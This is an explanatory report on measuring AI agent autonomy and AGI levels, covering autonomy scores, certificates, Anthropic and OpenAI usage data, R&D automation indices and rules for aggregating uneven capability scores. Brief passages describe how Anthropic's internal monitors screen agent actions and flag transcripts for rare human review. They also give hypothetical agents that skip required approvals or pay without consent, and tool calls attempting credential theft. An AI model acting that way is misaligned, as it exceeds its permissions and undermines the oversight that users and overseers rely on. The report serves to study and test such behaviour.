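The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1, and an organisation can choose them to suit its circumstances. If an agent created 12 of its 20 tasks and consulted its user on five, IR is 0.6 and CR is 0.25. With equal weights, its score is 0.675.

The score depends heavily on how finely the agent divides its work. Suppose a user assigns three tasks, and the agent creates three more and consults the user on three of the six. IR, CR and the score are all 0.5. If the agent instead creates 12 tasks for the same work and still consults the user three times, IR rises to 0.8, CR falls to 0.2 and the score rises to 0.8, even though the user's involvement hasn't changed. A consultation also counts the same whether the user clicks "approve" or spends an hour explaining the problem.

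Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer game, a simulation in which a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer each try to keep enough stock without paying too much to hold it. A language model ran each company. In 240 runs, the researchers varied one company's instructions from Level 1 to Level 5, using wording close to that of Feng and colleagues, and kept the other three at Level 3.

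The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83, with only a few runs near the bottom. The Level 1 instructions put the user in charge of all decisions, so a working measure should have produced many low scores. The researchers conclude that prompts may not fully control an agent's autonomy and that their set-up had limited sensitivity. The score itself may also be flawed, because every agent started with three fixed goals that encouraged it to create its own tasks, which would raise the initiative rate at any level.

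Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the other two companies showed no clear relationship. This is some evidence that autonomy and performance are separate, but it isn't evidence about the value of help, because the simulated user approved every request and never offered information.

Somebody would also have to choose cut-offs to turn the score into a level. The score is probably most useful for monitoring one agent over time, since a sudden fall in the consultation rate would be worth investigating whatever the absolute score. Lassiter and Bent list a related measure, the human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks on which a supervisor had to step in. This rate would fall if the agent improved, but it would also fall if the supervisor stopped paying attention.

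### Certificates that set a maximum

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate that would cap an agent's level of autonomy. To get one, a developer submits an autonomy case to show that the agent behaves at a particular level "and no higher". The case is modelled on the safety cases that engineers write to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. It lays out objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. If the certifier's own tests don't support the case, the developer has to revise the case or the agent.

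Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help them choose which agents to combine, because in a team made up entirely of Level 1 agents, every agent would be waiting for instructions. But the user in this scheme may be another AI system, so a Level 3 certificate doesn't guarantee that the agent consults a person.

The assisted evaluation measures how independently an agent can work and still succeed, whereas the certificate limits how independently it behaves. Suppose a travel agent program could make 95% of bookings correctly by itself, but its developer has made it ask before every payment. In the round with no user, it might wait forever and fail, which would correctly put it at Level 4. If the tester removes the step where it asks, it reaches Level 5. The second result measures the program's ability, not whether it stays within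 the certificate's limit.

The opposite case is a weak agent that never asks for anything. It succeeds on 55% of tasks alone, so if the standby user may help only on request, it scores 55% in every round. With *T* at 80%, it never qualifies for a level, although its design is clearly Level 5.

A certificate therefore needs two findings, which could combine like this:

| Agent | Highest level at which it reaches *T* | Highest level at which it behaves | Reasonable decision |
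|---|---|---|---|
| Able to work alone, always asks before paying | 5 | 4 | Certify at Level 4 |
| Needs advice, but never asks for it | 3 | 5 | Refuse until the developer redesigns it |
| Needs approvals, but pays anyway if nobody replies | 4 | 5 | Refuse until the developer fixes the fallback |

The third column needs a different kind of test, in which the tester tries to make the agent exceed its limit, for example with a user who is slow to reply, rejects its proposals or tells it to hurry up. Showing that the agent skips a required approval in fewer than 1% of runs would take 299 runs with no skipped approvals, the same number needed to support a claim of 99% success. Assisted evaluation is still useful for choosing which level to apply for, one of the purposes Feng and colleagues give for it.

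#### Levels without tests

The five levels have spread faster than the proposed test for them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort companies' internal agents by risk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes only products at Level 2 or above and records the autonomy levels of 30 agents. Although Feng was a co-author, the researchers worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and didn't test the agents' behaviour. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, so outsiders would struggle to assemble an autonomy case for most of these products.

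*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) goes further by requiring evidence for each level, for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. At Level 2, where the agent might draft a flood map for an analyst to edit, it must report the map's accuracy and mark the uncertain areas. At Level 3, it must succeed on every one of several attempts at replayed past events and decline to answer when it should. No benchmark in the field reports both Level 3 results, so the paper finds that no agent has passed even the first of its gates and that current evidence supports only Levels 1 and 2. Even an agent good enough for Level 3 could not be shown to qualify until such a benchmark existed.

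## What real use shows about a system's level

An assisted evaluation imitates the way people supervise an agent. Developers of popular agents can also study actual supervision through field data, which are records of how people use and supervise a system in their own work. In 2026, Anthropic used field data to measure how much independence people give its agents, and both Anthropic and OpenAI used such data to grade how far AI has taken over their research.

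Field data are good evidence of what an agent has done. If an agent worked by itself for 45 minutes and the user kept the result, it can do that job at least once outside a test. Field data are much weaker evidence of what an agent can't do, or how often it would succeed at other work, because people choose which jobs to give it.

### Where the records come from

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources, Claude Code and the public API. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and Anthropic's researchers can follow a session there from the first request to the last. The public API is the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one request to the next. Its researchers therefore analysed 998,481 individual tool calls, each a single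 action such as running a program or sending a message.

An agent that edits files 200 times in an afternoon counts 200 times as much in this sample as one that makes a single payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, but its share of the jobs people give agents may be smaller.

Some of the figures come directly from the logs, such as how long a run lasted or whether the user had switched approvals off. Others are judgments, such as whether a task was complex or whether the agent succeeded. Privacy constraints prevent Anthropic's staff from inspecting the conversations, so Claude makes these judgments, and staff validate them against internal data where they can. The logged figures are more trustworthy, but they can only be used to answer narrower questions.

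Outsiders can collect some of this evidence too. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a software vendor, combines activity records from Claude Code with productivity data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. Together, these make it possible to compare how long an agent ran with how much work resulted.

### Unattended runs

Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

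A developer could easily use the second figure to claim that its agent "works unsupervised for 45 minutes", although 99.9% of turns are shorter. Turn length can also fall when a model improves, because a better model may finish the same job sooner. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two explanations, neither related to the model's abilities: the number of users doubled by mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

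The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. The researchers infer that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and call the difference a "deployment overhang". They also point to Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, but warn that time horizons and turn lengths aren't directly comparable.

The smooth rise is decent evidence that habits and products matter as well as models. It doesn't show that users would have been happy with the results if they had given the agent more freedom, since an agent left alone for longer can also spend longer making mistakes. Data from Anthropic's staff help a little with this question. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks were hardest and which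 had succeeded, and few customers know the tool as well as Anthropic's staff do.

### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble.

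That is plausible, but two other effects would produce similar numbers. First, longer turns leave more time to interrupt. If, hypothetically, a new user's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average two, the interruption rates are 5% and 4.5% per minute, so the experienced user isn't watching any more closely. Second, the experienced users are an unusual group. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who were uneasy about the agent had probably stopped using it long before then.

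Observed autonomy also depends on the default setting. If Anthropic had shipped Claude Code with approvals off, many new users would presumably have left them off, and the same model would have looked far more autonomous from the first day.

These habits don't fit neatly on Feng and colleagues' ladder. A user who approves every command and one who has switched approvals off are using the same model at different levels. Even the second user isn't quite a Level 5 observer, because an observer has only an off-switch and a Claude Code user can interrupt with a correction and let the agent continue. Usage data therefore show a range of levels for a single product.

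On the API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. An assisted evaluation would probably show more human involvement on complex tasks, since an agent needs more help with harder work. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that harder tasks may come from more experienced users. Low supervision in real use is therefore poor evidence that an agent needs little supervision.

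Claude also limits its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it does this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) is to offer the user a choice between approaches. People most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some interrupt because they have had enough help (7%), want to do the next step themselves (7%) or have changed what they want (5%), so an interruption doesn't always mean the agent has failed.

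### Asking a model to rate autonomy

To score autonomy on the API, Anthropic gave Claude each tool call with its context and asked for a number from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores.

Agents that monitor the health of a computer system scored 8.0 for autonomy, and agents that send meeting reminders scored 7.6. Agents that retrieve medical records for a user scored 3.2. A simple script can check whether a server is running, so the high scores don't reflect skill. This is to be expected if autonomy is separate from capability, but it also means the scores can't be used to determine a system's capability level. One of the highest-scoring groups, at 8.3, consisted of attempts to gain unauthorised access and steal credentials.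 Anthropic thinks many such cases are security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades its agents place are real.

The researchers gave Claude no rigid criteria for each number, so that its ratings could reflect factors they hadn't anticipated. They warn that the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any single score. A rule that an agent is "highly autonomous" at 7 or above would therefore have little justification, and a new rating model might use the scale differently.

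The Economic Index, Anthropic's regular report on how people use Claude, rates whole conversations. In January 2026, it introduced five kinds of measure: the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, Claude's success, and whether the conversation is for work, education or personal use. Claude produces these ratings from transcripts, and Anthropic used the success ratings in its estimates of job coverage. Someone who asks for a finished report gives Claude more autonomy than someone who asks for comments on each paragraph, even if the same model answers both. Because Claude also rates the same transcripts for success and complexity, researchers can check whether people who delegate more get worse results.

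The user affects measures of skill as well as autonomy. Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input, so a measure of Claude's skill in real use partly reflects who is using it. In another study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that people make most of the planning decisions and Claude makes most of the execution decisions. A single score for the whole session would hide that division.

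When staff checked the API ratings, Claude was nearly always right when it rated a tool call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Its estimate that 73% of tool calls had a person in the loop is therefore too high. If it made that mistake on a fifth of the calls with no human involvement, the true share would be about 66%, because 66% plus a fifth of the remaining 34% is roughly 73%.

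### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the same approach to its own research. Its R&D Automation Index uses a six-step scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels and gives the results for August:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work |
|---|---|---|
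| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, builds, tests and deploys a solution | None |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large portions of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or gives assistance | Less than 10% |

In February, the share at AL4 had been under 1%.

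The Chinese press report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

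Using a separate grader prevents one model from marking its own notes, but both models are Claude and may share blind spots, such as crediting an AI for work that a person steered in unrecorded conversations. If the grader caught every AL4 task but also mistakenly promoted a tenth of the collaborative tasks to AL4, the true share could be about 19% rather than the reported 26%. The February figure gives some reassurance, because with the same error rate the grader would have reported at least 2% if a fifth of the work had been collaborative then. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

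The date of the task list is another weakness, just as the date of the weights can be in a task share. Anthropic drew its list from July 2026, when agents were already in use throughout the company. If cheap agents lead researchers to run many small experiments they would never have run by hand, AI-led work becomes a larger part of the total without replacing anything people did.

#### Who supervises the agents

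AL4 requires a person to supervise, but most of the checking at Anthropic is automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system examines every action before it happens. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a person.

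Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. At that rate, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and human reviewers see roughly one in every one to two million. The researchers who assign the tasks presumably look at the results too. "Leads under human supervision" could therefore mean that a scientist reads every line or only glances at a summary, and the index assigns the same level in both cases.

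### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman had set the September deadline in October 2025.

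Most of the evidence concerns how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The August figure is nearly 25 hours per researcher workday, which is possible because many agents run in parallel. Running time includes failed attempts, so it doesn't measure labour. eWeek similarly says that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

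How often researchers ask colleagues for help may be more persuasive evidence, because measuring it doesn't require a model to rate anything. OpenAI's researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence supports only a claim about troubleshooting.

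OpenAI also used a model to judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks whose true outcome it could find out. Success generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict the definition, since an intern works under direction and, in Anthropic's data, people also step in when an agent isn't stuck, but it does limit what the claim means. By October, agents were succeeding at 35% of tasks of this length. If more than half of those successes still involved an intervention, agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks without one.

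Tasks of four to eight hours take a person one working day at most, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days. The definition also sets no required success rate. OpenAI's agents almost certainly qualify if "can carry out" means doing it at least once, but the published success rates suggest they don't if it means succeeding most of the time on tasks of several days.

#### A flat line?

Ramez Naam, who had compared METR's horizons with OpenAI's real-work results, read the September chart of success on research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures show success rising between March and October, which makes his reading look too pessimistic. But even a flat line wouldn't have shown that the agents had stopped improving, because the researchers choose the tasks and could choose harder ones as the agents improve.

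Suppose, with invented figures, that in January 80% of the tasks in one time band are routine and the rest are open-ended. Agents succeed at 30% of the routine tasks and 5% of the open-ended ones, so their overall success rate is 25%. By July, they have improved to 40% on routine tasks and 10% on open-ended ones, so researchers give them more of the difficult work, and the two kinds are now equally common. The overall rate is still 25%. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. The choice of tasks could also raise the overall rate, since monitoring experiments, a use that has grown quickly, may be easy for an agent.

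### Did the research get faster?

If AI systems do much of a company's research, its models should improve more quickly, which can be measured without rating transcripts. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report whose central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speedup of more than two times plausible.

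METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

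Some of this depends on unreleased models, so outsiders could easily have missed it. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A doubling in speed still doesn't place Claude at a particular level of autonomy. If AI led none of the work but halved the time people spend on 90% of it, the whole would take 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR describes a similar situation. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, but finds that people remain in control and mainly use the models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

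Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This is hard to believe for whole jobs, because if AI can't speed up even 10% of a person's work, that person can be at most ten times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier figure of four. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

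### Separating the system from its setting

Anthropic's researchers conclude that the autonomy an agent exercises is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". To support a claim about the model, a developer would have to keep the user and the product constant.

A developer could measure the effect of defaults by giving half of its new users an agent that asks before each action and the other half one that asks only before risky actions. Any difference in unattended running time would then come from the setting. Comparing people with similar experience would reduce the effect of trust but not remove it, because people who trust agents use them more.

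Price is harder to deal with. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. At $600 a day, a customer would pay $150,000 over 250 working days. A customer facing that bill would probably start fewer agents and stop them sooner, so the same model would look less autonomous outside OpenAI than inside it. A price cut could make it look more autonomous without any change to the model.

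To control for the choice of tasks, a company could save a random sample of real tasks, with the files as they stood at the time, and give the same sample to each new model. This would have shown whether Naam's flat line came from the agents or from harder tasks. The sample would become outdated as the company's research changed, and a model trained on later code might have seen the answers. Drawing a fresh sample each year would limit both problems.

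Checking the ratings takes less work. If people from outside Anthropic rated a random 400 of its 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, an estimate near 26% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm a rise from under 1%, and to expose a grader that was wrongly rating a tenth of the collaborative tasks at a higher level.

The raters would need to see the underlying records, which companies are reluctant to share. Anthropic let METR see a great deal, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*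 (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster. That reason seems strong for withholding research methods but much weaker for withholding a list of ratings, which could show how much of a task Claude did without revealing the task.

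## Combining uneven results into one level

A tester who measures a system's abilities, time horizon and task share usually gets results that point to different levels. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. This pattern, in which a system is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, is called a jagged profile.

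A system with uneven abilities has no obvious place on a scale of levels, because assigning it a single level means assuming that its abilities rise together. In AI systems, they do so only loosely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores for mathematics and reasoning rose sharply, but scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change.

Morris and colleagues let a system fail some tasks, but they classify its generality only as narrow or general. Lassiter and Bent report that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to this and propose five levels, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Five levels describe partial breadth better than two, but they don't show which kinds it hasn't mastered, so a system that can't learn and one that can't see could end up on the same level.

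### Unevenness within a single skill

Dividing intelligence into ten abilities doesn't remove the problem, because a system can be uneven within each one. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 155 open-ended science questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. They kept asking for another idea until the model repeated itself or stopped making sense, then counted the ideas.

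Models that did well on a similar test of general creativity tended to do well on the science questions, with a correlation of 0.76, but the rankings differed. Claude models did better at science than expected from their general creativity scores. OpenAI's models improved at general creativity but levelled off at science. Results also varied within science, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong on condensed matter physics and weaker on nanoscience.

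Stronger models also varied more from question to question. The scoring may explain part of this, since a model that averages two ideas per question has less room to vary than one that averages 30. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the findings about their particular strengths are probably out of date.

Even a tiny system can have a very low average error and still fail seriously in some cases. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small neural networks to predict the next step of a game whose correct probabilities he could calculate exactly. On ordinary games, their average error was less than a thirtieth of his pass mark. On move sequences he constructed to probe them, their worst predictions put about a quarter of the probability on the wrong outcomes. This shows why a tester shouldn't rely only on typical cases, though it isn't evidence that large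 models fail in the same way.

### Gans's bridge

Users may also run into a system's weak spots more often than its average score suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares what a system knows to the pylons of a bridge. The system answers correctly at each pylon and guesses in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of long spans.

Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But somebody walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

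0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If a bridge's pylons stand at random points, the span a user is standing on is on average twice as long as the average span. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The bridge is therefore unsafe for a user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres, although the engineer's figure makes it look safe.

Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This halves the average span to 2.5 metres and the average weighted by length to 3.4 metres. The walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long spans. Gans sees this as one reason surprising failures persist while headline scores rise.

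In the model, users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Real users learn to avoid some of the weak spots. A benchmark that drew its tasks at random from real work would already measure the 6.8 metres, so the warning applies mainly to benchmarks that give every topic equal weight, however often it comes up.

### Five rules for the same ten scores

Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 are 90 for general knowledge, 100 for reading and writing, 100 for mathematics, 70 for on-the-spot reasoning, 40 for working memory, 0 for memory storage, 40 for memory retrieval, 40 for vision, 60 for hearing and 30 for speed. The aggregation rule determines what these add up to:

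| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27 | 57 | A point in one domain makes up for a missing point in any other |
| Median | 25 | 50 | Only the middle of the ranking matters |
| Domains scoring 50 or more | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | A domain passes or fails, and a high pass can't rescue a fail |
| Geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) | 0 | 0 | Strengths partly make up for weaknesses, but nothing makes up for a zero |
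| Minimum | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes up for the weakest domain |

If a level required a score of 50, GPT-5's mean would meet it, its median would only just meet it, and its geometric mean and minimum would fall short. If the level required 50 in most domains, GPT-5 would miss it by one domain.

The mean can be the same for very different systems. Suppose a system had GPT-5's scores except for 60 in reading and writing and 40 in memory storage. Its mean would still be 57, but its geometric mean would be 53 instead of GPT-5's 0. The median can stay the same despite large improvements. For example, raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 40 wouldn't change it. The minimum depends only on the worst domain, and it is 0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

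Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth. But whether one ability can make up for another is partly a question of fact, and the answer differs between abilities. A patient user can put up with a slow system, and a transcript can replace hearing in many jobs, but a system that forgets every instruction overnight is much harder to work around. All five rules nevertheless treat a zero for speed the same as a zero for memory storage.

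### The coherence-based measure

Someone who can't decide how far strengths should make up for weaknesses could average over the possible answers. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, does this with the generalised mean, a family of rules controlled by one number, *p*:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the definition at 0 because 1/*p* doesn't exist there. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter than the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For a system with two scores, 100 and 25, these rules give 62.5, 50, 40 and 25 respectively.

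The coherence score is the average of M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M(*p*) d*p*

Fourati gets 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5, compared with means of 27 and 58. He used a version of GPT-5's profile that adds up to 58. The stricter measure puts GPT-5 much further from AGI but makes progress look faster, because the score more than tripled while the mean roughly doubled.

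#### One zero

Most of the gap between 58 and 24 comes from a single domain. A zero in any domain makes M(*p*) zero whenever *p* is zero or negative, which is half of the range of *p*. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have a mean of 90 and a coherence score of about 38.

Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 while its other scores stay the same. Under his formula, this would raise the coherence score from 24 to about 55 and the mean by three points. Even a memory score of 10, which is one point on the original scale, would raise the coherence score to just under 50. The verdict therefore depends heavily on whether a tester scores a very weak performance as zero or slightly above it.

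Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid multiplying by zero, so he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. Using a number a thousand times smaller would halve the 16, and using one point out of 100 would raise it to 39. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22 with true zeros.

The measure also depends on how finely the tester divides abilities. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning is a weighted average of five narrower scores: 100 each for deduction, theory of mind (working out what other people think) and planning, 50 for induction and 0 for adaptation. Fourati finds that a weighted geometric mean of the five would be 19. The hearing score would fall from 60 to almost zero, because GPT-5 has zeros for rhythm and musical judgement. If a tester divided abilities finely enough, nearly every educated adult would have a zero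 somewhere, and under a strict rule people wouldn't count as generally intelligent.

#### Checking the measure

Fourati argues that the coherence score matches other evidence better than the mean does. GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is fairly close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles, and GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the makers chose to make the test, and a harder set of puzzles would have matched a stricter formula.

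He also applies the method to 17 public benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro has a coherence score of 67. These benchmarks don't test long-term memory storage, so the score doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro is nearly three times as general as GPT-5.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking in the same data. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the mean of the 17 scores, 58 to 57, but loses on the harmonic mean, 11 to 17. The main reasons are a test of locating items on a screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Sonnet 36.2%, and a set of very hard mathematics problems, where they scored 1.0% and 1.6%. The mathematics scores show a drawback of strict rules. Both models are good at mathematics, so a gap of 0.6 points on a very hard test is little evidence of weakness, yet it affects the harmonic mean more than the large gap on the screen test.

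### The AAI-Index

Fourati's measure produces a score but no levels. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, produces both. He scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes and combines them into the AAI-Index (AAI stands for "autonomous AI"), a weighted geometric mean. He also sets numerical gates for levels from AAI-0, a fixed script, to AAI-4, "full AGI". These are the gates for the upper levels:

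| Axis | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Use of tools | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Self-revision | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Coordination with other agents | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Physical action | optional | optional | optional | 0.5 |
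| Accurate, calibrated beliefs | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Work done per dollar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1 |

A system also has to pass separate checks. At AAI-2, for example, it has to keep at least 80% of its index for seven days while testers change the interfaces it uses and nobody repairs it.

The gates are a stricter version of the minimum rule, with a different threshold for each ability. The level depends on the gates, not directly on the index. A software agent that scores 1.0 on every axis except generality, where it scores 0.85, would have an index of 0.98 but miss the last gate for AAI-4. Another agent that only just meets every AAI-4 gate would have an index of about 0.8 and get the higher level, provided it passes the other checks. Using the index to measure progress through the levels could therefore put the two agents in the wrong order.

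#### Where the weights come from

Chojecki presents the weights as defaults and, in the table that sets them, gives no reason for counting self-revision three times as much as physical action. For software agents, he drops physical action and says its weight of 0.5 is shared "equally" among planning, memory and tools, but he raises each by 0.25, which adds 0.75 in total. The error is harmless because the formula divides by the total weight, but it suggests that he chose the weights by judgment rather than calculating them.

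The index depends less on the weights than on where the zero point of each axis is set. A system that scores 0.2 on self-revision and 0.8 on everything else has an index of 0.65, and cutting the weight on self-revision to 1 would raise it only to 0.69. Chojecki suggests setting the zero point at a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned agent built on one language model. An agent that only equals the baseline on one axis then scores 0 there, which makes its whole index 0. The rules for AAI-0 and AAI-1 require a self-revision score of exactly 0, so every system on those two levels has an index of 0, from a simple script to a capable assistant.

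The choice of axes also reflects a view of what AGI is. A system that never improves itself can't reach AAI-4, however well it does everything else. If a price cut raised an agent's score for work per dollar from 0.4 to 0.8, its index would rise by about 7% without any change in what the agent can do.

Success at real work would be the best evidence of how much each axis matters, as it would be for DeepMind's faculties. Chojecki's illustrations use synthetic experiments, so they can't settle the question.

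The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues is a plain mean, so high scores in some domains can offset low scores in others. GPT-5 scored 57 despite a zero in one domain. Chojecki nonetheless describes the score as "non-compensatory in spirit".

### One general factor?

Averaging would be easier to defend if a single underlying ability drove all of a system's scores. In people, the strongest common pattern in mental test scores, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

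Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for the same pattern among AI models released between 2019 and 2025. He uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. Nineteen models had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores.

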